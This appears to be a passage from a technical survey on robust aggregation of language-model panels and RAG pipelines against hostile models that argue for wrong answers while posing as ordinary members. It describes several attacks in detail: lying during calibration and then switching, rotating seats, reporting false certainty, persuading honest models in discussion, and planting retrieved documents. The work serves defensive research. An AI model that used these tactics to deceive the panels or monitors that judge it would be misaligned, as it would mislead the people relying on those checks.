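Reliability weights matter much more when some models are hostile. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, built a panel of three small models, with competences of about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68, to judge whether claims were true or false. Each model first answered alone, then joined two rounds of discussion in which it could propose an answer, challenge another model or concede to one.

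The researchers gave one or two of the models a hostile role. A hostile model had the correct answer but argued for a wrong one while posing as an ordinary member. The test covered 1,500 claims, each run three times.

The table compares methods of combining the models' answers. Every method except simple majority and the unsupervised estimate used about 25 calibration questions with known answers, and the hostile models were already lying on those questions.

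| Method | No hostile model | One hostile model | Two hostile models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Majority after removing models no better than chance | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Unsupervised reliability estimate | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |
| One weight per model | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Logistic regression on the models' moves | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Fuller error model | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

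The fuller error model records how often each language model supports each answer when a particular answer is correct. On true-or-false claims, each language model therefore has two error rates, one for true claims and one for false claims, similar to the two weights that correct for a biased judge. With one hostile language model, the results of the fuller error model and logistic regression did not differ significantly.

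Another method, in which a stronger model read the panel members' arguments and composed the final answer, was a poor defence. Its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 56.1% with one hostile model and 48.3% with two. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, it scored 38.0% with one hostile model, compared with 44.2% for simple majority. The weighted methods ignore the text of the arguments, so a persuasive lie can't influence them directly.

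The fuller error model did especially well on PubMedQA, where it was right 84.0% of the time against two hostile models, compared with 20.9% for simple majority. On MMLU, logistic regression was more accurate, at 74.3% to the fuller model's 72.1%. The fuller model can learn which wrong answers a hostile model prefers on PubMedQA because "maybe" means the same thing in every question, while an exam option like B has no fixed meaning. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled the answer labels separately for each question, the fuller model's accuracy fell to 74.0% on PubMedQA but hardly changed on MMLU.

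A panel may not be the best choice if nobody attacks it. A system that builds and scores its own arguments about each claim, partly with a stronger model, was right 78.8% of the time without consulting the panel. But its accuracy fell by 24 to 28 percentage points when the researchers put a hostile model inside it.

### How a consistent liar becomes evidence

With reliability weighting, a panel with two hostile models can be more accurate than a panel with none. When two models were hostile, each gave the wrong first answer to true-or-false claims about 87% of the time. A negative weight reverses these answers, so each hostile model is as informative as one that is right 87% of the time. Its log-odds weight is −1.90, which is larger in magnitude than the best honest model's weight of 1.04.

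In one example from Stan and Napoletano, both hostile models argued that a true claim was false. The honest model first answered "true", switched to "false" under pressure, and then switched back.

| Model | Share of its calibration moves that favoured the truth | Weight | Moves for "true" | Moves for "false" | Evidence for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile 1 | 0.21 | −0.55 | 0 | 3 | +1.18 |
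| Hostile 2 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 0 | 1 | +0.24 |
| Honest | 0.60 | +1.12 | 2 | 1 | +0.71 |

The evidence adds up to 2.12 after rounding, which corresponds to an 89% probability that the claim is true. The two hostile models contribute two thirds of that total. Each additional move by the same model counts for less, so the first hostile model's three moves add 1.18 instead of 1.65.

The method sets these weights by comparing each model's calibration score with the panel's average and treating an average model as slightly better than chance. As a result, the honest model's 0.60 counts as 0.75 and the first hostile model's 0.21 counts as 0.37. If the weights were instead the plain log-odds of the calibration scores (−1.32, −0.90 and 0.41), the weighted vote would be "true" even if all three models voted "false".

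The unsupervised method, which used Dawid–Skene to estimate reliability from agreement, failed because it had no known answers to show which models were lying. Suppose two models usually agree with each other and disagree with the third. Either the pair is reliable and the third model is usually wrong, or the pair is lying and the third is usually right. With two possible answers, both explanations fit the reports equally well.

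The method started from the majority's answers, so it treated the two hostile models as reliable. In one run it was right 17.5% of the time, and reversing all its decisions would have raised that to 82.5%. On MMLU, it followed a hostile model in all 1,500 trials and was right 0.1% of the time. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method for comparing pairs also offers no guarantee for a panel this small.

A few questions with known answers are enough to distinguish a model that is usually wrong from one that is usually right. On 25 calibration questions, a model that is right 13% of the time gets about three right, while one that is right two thirds of the time gets about 17. In tests without attackers, most of the methods hardly became more accurate with more than 25 labels.

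### Should the panel reverse a liar or ignore it?

Wang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and *Beyond Majority Voting* all favor ignoring sources that do worse than chance over reversing their votes. In Wang and colleagues' three-source example, reversing such a source's vote cut the guaranteed accuracy from 65% to 39%. Stan and Napoletano's results show how much reversal can help when the attackers don't adapt.

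The clearest comparison uses only the models' first answers, with two hostile models. Removing the models that did no better than chance gave 66.1% accuracy, because it left one honest model to decide almost every claim. Allowing negative weights gave 93.3%. The log-odds formula predicts a similar figure of about 91% for the best rule when two sources are each wrong 87% of the time, a third is right 66% of the time and all three err independently.

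But attackers can exploit negative weights, as in Wang and colleagues' example. Suppose both hostile models give wrong answers throughout calibration and then switch to right ones. Their weights of −1.90 each now count against the right answer, and the honest model's weight of 0.66 is too small to outweigh them. The panel would be wrong every time, while a panel that ignored the hostile models would still be right 66% of the time. Stan and Napoletano don't measure this risk, because they leave for future work the case of attackers who know how the panel combines answers.

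A simulation showed that constant lying is a poor attack on reliability weighting. It changed a fixed share of the moves made by two of the three models. When those models always supported the wrong answer, using one weight per model gave 91.5% accuracy. When only 40% of their moves were corrupted, accuracy was 68.4%, the lowest for this rule in the test. At that rate the two models were close to guessing, so their votes carried little information, whether trusted or reversed. Simple majority was right 59.6% of the time against the same attack.

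### When the calibration no longer fits

Reversal works only if a hostile model lies during calibration, keeps lying afterwards and stays in the same *seat*, the panel position whose record the decision maker tracks. Stan and Napoletano tested what happens when each condition fails.

In the first test, two models behaved honestly during calibration and turned hostile afterwards, a form of camouflage. Using one weight per model gave 17% accuracy, compared with 37% for simple majority, because calibration had given high weights to the models that later lied. Ignoring unreliable models didn't help either, because these two had looked reliable.

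Recalibrating with recent questions reduces the damage. The researchers varied the share of calibration questions on which the models had already turned hostile:

| Share of calibration questions with hostile behaviour | Accuracy with one weight per model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 100% | 72% |

The fuller error model needed more hostile examples to recover. It reached only 26% when a fifth of the calibration questions showed hostile behaviour, but 90% when all of them did. It has more to estimate, so a few hostile examples affect it less.

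A decision maker can also watch for changes in the models' error rates between calibrations. The measured change was more than twice what random variation would produce when hostile behaviour appeared on a fifth of the questions, but barely distinguishable from noise when it appeared on a tenth. This check requires new questions with known answers, and it can't undo decisions made before the recalibration.

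The second test made two of the three seats hostile on each question, chosen at random. When the hostile seats always voted for wrong answers, using one weight per model gave 30.4% accuracy. All three seats had equally bad records, so comparing each with the panel's average showed no difference between them. The fuller error model, which doesn't make that comparison, estimated that all three seats were usually wrong, reversed all their votes and reached 81.1% accuracy.

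Rotating attackers can avoid this by lying less often. When the simulation corrupted 20% or 40% of the hostile seats' moves, no weighted method beat simple majority. The decision maker can prevent rotation if each seat always runs the same model under the same control. In an open system where anyone can take a seat, a seat's record may come from someone who has already left.

In the third test, the hostile models kept lying but changed how they chose their wrong answers. Some picked a wrong option at random, while others picked the one that was easiest to defend. Stan and Napoletano calibrated the panel on one kind and tested it against the other. The questions had three or four options, and hostile models held two of the panel's seats.

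The fuller error model was right 84.2% of the time on PubMedQA when behaviour stayed the same, but after a change its accuracy was between 52.8% and 57.8% across the two datasets. Logistic regression fell to 31.9% in the worst case. Using one weight per model kept accuracy between 53.1% and 70.8%, because the weight depends only on how often a model is right, not on which wrong answer it tends to give. The most accurate method against a predictable attacker is therefore risky if the attacker may change tactics.

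### Discussion spreads the attack

Using only the models' first answers, from before the discussion, usually made the panel more accurate under attack. With two hostile models and true-or-false claims, it raised accuracy by about 20 points, to 93.3%, for the method that gives each model one weight, and from 89.2% to 93.6% for the method with a fuller error model. Across the datasets and attacks, Stan and Napoletano found that first answers gave higher accuracy in eleven of twelve such comparisons.

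Discussion hurt the panel because hostile models persuaded honest ones. With one hostile model, honest models switched to its answer about 11% of the time on true-or-false claims, 19% on PubMedQA and 3% on MMLU. A negative weight corrects for the hostile model's own report, but an honest model that has switched still has a positive weight, so its vote counts in favor of the hostile model's answer.

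Without attackers, discussion made little difference to accuracy on true-or-false claims. It corrected 185 of the 4,500 decisions but made 168 correct ones wrong. It helped more on MMLU, where it corrected 82 decisions and made 51 wrong. For yes-or-no questions, then, the panel loses almost no accuracy if the answers are collected separately.

If the models must agree among themselves, they can fail even when none are hostile. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small Qwen3 models to settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. The models had no reason to prefer any number. With no hostile members, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Warning the larger model that hostile members might be present, when there were none, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

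The hostile models that Berdoz and colleagues added mostly prevented the group from agreeing and rarely caused it to settle on an invalid result. A program that counts separate answers avoids this weakness because it can decide while the models still disagree.

### Who should judge a model's confidence?

Stan and Napoletano found that weighting votes by each model's self-reported confidence, which a decision maker could do without calibration questions, was no more accurate than a simple majority vote, even without attackers. The models' average reported confidence was about 0.83, but they were right only about 73% of the time.

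In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results from a method in which models share their answers and confidence. Each model adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

In the tests, six of the seven models counted as faulty. When all the models could communicate with one another, the average model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 70% to 90%. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and it fell with some other network layouts.

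The faulty models in this test can't have always given wrong answers. If six of the seven models had done so, average accuracy before communication would have been at most 14%, but it was 70%. The pilot study used weaker models in the faulty role. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models answer them well and weak models don't. The results therefore show that stated confidence can sometimes identify the better model, which is much easier than resisting an attacker.

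If the voting rule averages the confidence behind each answer instead of adding it up, a hostile model can win by reporting that it is certain. One model that reports a confidence of 1.00 beats six that agree on another answer with a confidence of 0.95.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity instead of using its self-reported confidence. The estimate comes from a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. When all the models could communicate, this version brought all seven to the right answer on every question, although only one had it at the start. But the decision maker has to be able to inspect every model, because someone who runs a hostile model on their own computer could send false readings.

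Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, instead have each model score its own answer and every answer it receives. The model discards up to three of the answers that score below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. The process runs for six rounds. A hostile model can still send a false answer, but it can't set the score that other models give that answer.

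The researchers compared this with the method based on self-reported confidence, using seven models and hostile members that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the share of questions on which the majority of honest models ended with the right answer. The ranges cover different network layouts.

| Test | Hostile models | Self-reported confidence | Scored by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
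| 100 competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 1 | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025, a harder mathematics contest | 3 | 10% | 93% |

In the last test, the four honest models were copies of GPT-5.6-sol, and all of them answered every question correctly before communicating. A simple majority of the seven first answers would therefore have been right every time. Six rounds of scoring and revision lowered the honest models' accuracy to 93%, so even the successful defence did worse than no discussion.

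With seven models and six rounds, the defence also requires 91 language model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote on first answers. It makes more sense when weaker models need help. In a test on a larger set of mathematics problems, it raised the weaker honest models' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger ones also improved slightly.

Receiver scoring works only if the receiver can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident model may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attack, in which the hostile models repeated wrong answers from a weaker model. An attacker who wrote answers to score well with the receiving models might do better, as the hostile models did against the method that read the panel's arguments.

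Separate judges can spread this risk. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), one group of models writes answers and another group scores them on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. A few extreme scores affect this median much less than they would affect an average.

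On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the method was right 71% of the time. Two alternatives, in which a group votes on one leader's answer, were right 64% and 50% of the time. The researchers simulated these alternatives by assuming that each would accept an answer of a particular rank, rather than running the voting systems. In a separate example with eight honest judges, the method chose a correct answer against six hostile judges but failed against seven.

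That failure happened while honest judges were still a majority. The honest judges' scores varied widely, which gave the hostile judges more influence over the geometric median. The ordinary median of each answer's total score would have favored a correct answer even with seven hostile judges, by 66 points to 39.

### Voting over retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. An attacker may be able to plant false documents among the search results. If the model reads all the documents together, a single planted document can influence the whole answer.

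A voting system can treat each document as a separate source. A language model answers the question once for each document, without seeing the others, and a program then combines the answers. Suppose ten documents produce seven votes for A and three for B. If an attacker replaces one document, A still wins by at least six to four, but replacing two could produce a tie.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence of this kind that combines keywords or word probabilities from the separate answers. Its *certified accuracy* is the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the planted documents contain, as long as their number stays within a set limit. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 38%, while ordinary retrieval had none.

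This protection didn't reduce accuracy on that dataset. Without an attack, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It could certify only about half of its correct answers, but it resisted many attacks that its certificate didn't cover. In tests with two known kinds of attack, it reduced the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

Longer answers are harder to combine. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that reducing a text to keywords or word probabilities loses information, and that RobustRAG performs poorly on complex writing tasks and has limited accuracy when nobody attacks. Their method uses votes to select documents instead of words:

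1. A language model answers the question separately from each document.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. A program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another.
4. The language model writes the final answer from that group of documents.

If two groups are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, it chooses documents 1, 2 and 3 over documents 1, 2 and 5 if both groups are consistent. The search engine's ranking is a rough measure of reliability, because attackers usually find it harder to get a document to the top of the results.

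The method resembles Most Probable Realisation with equally trusted sources, since it looks for the largest group of documents that could all be honest. If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the method keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they outnumber the planted ones.

Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting any planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. This guarantee covers only the choice of documents, so the language model can still make a mistake when it writes the answer.

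The guarantee requires the checker to have a low error rate. For any two of the m honest documents, the probability that it wrongly reports a contradiction must be below μ/m, where μ is less than 1/2. This limit is at most 6.25% with ten documents, two of them planted, and at most 3.1% with twenty documents, four of them planted. As the number of documents grows, the guarantee becomes stronger, but the limit becomes stricter.

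The checker the researchers used is about 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% accurate on pairs designed to be difficult. The tests also measure whether it can distinguish agreement from irrelevance, so these figures don't translate directly into the error rates in the theorem. They still give little reason to assume the checker meets the condition. Even without an attack, a false contradiction can also reduce accuracy by leading the program to discard an honest document. Shen and colleagues nevertheless report that accuracy without an attack remained high and that the method did well on long answers.

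Later work also assumes that most search results are honest. In its standard test, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and plants only one. These limits apply to the number of planted documents, not the number of attackers, so one person who gets enough pages into the search results can exceed them alone.
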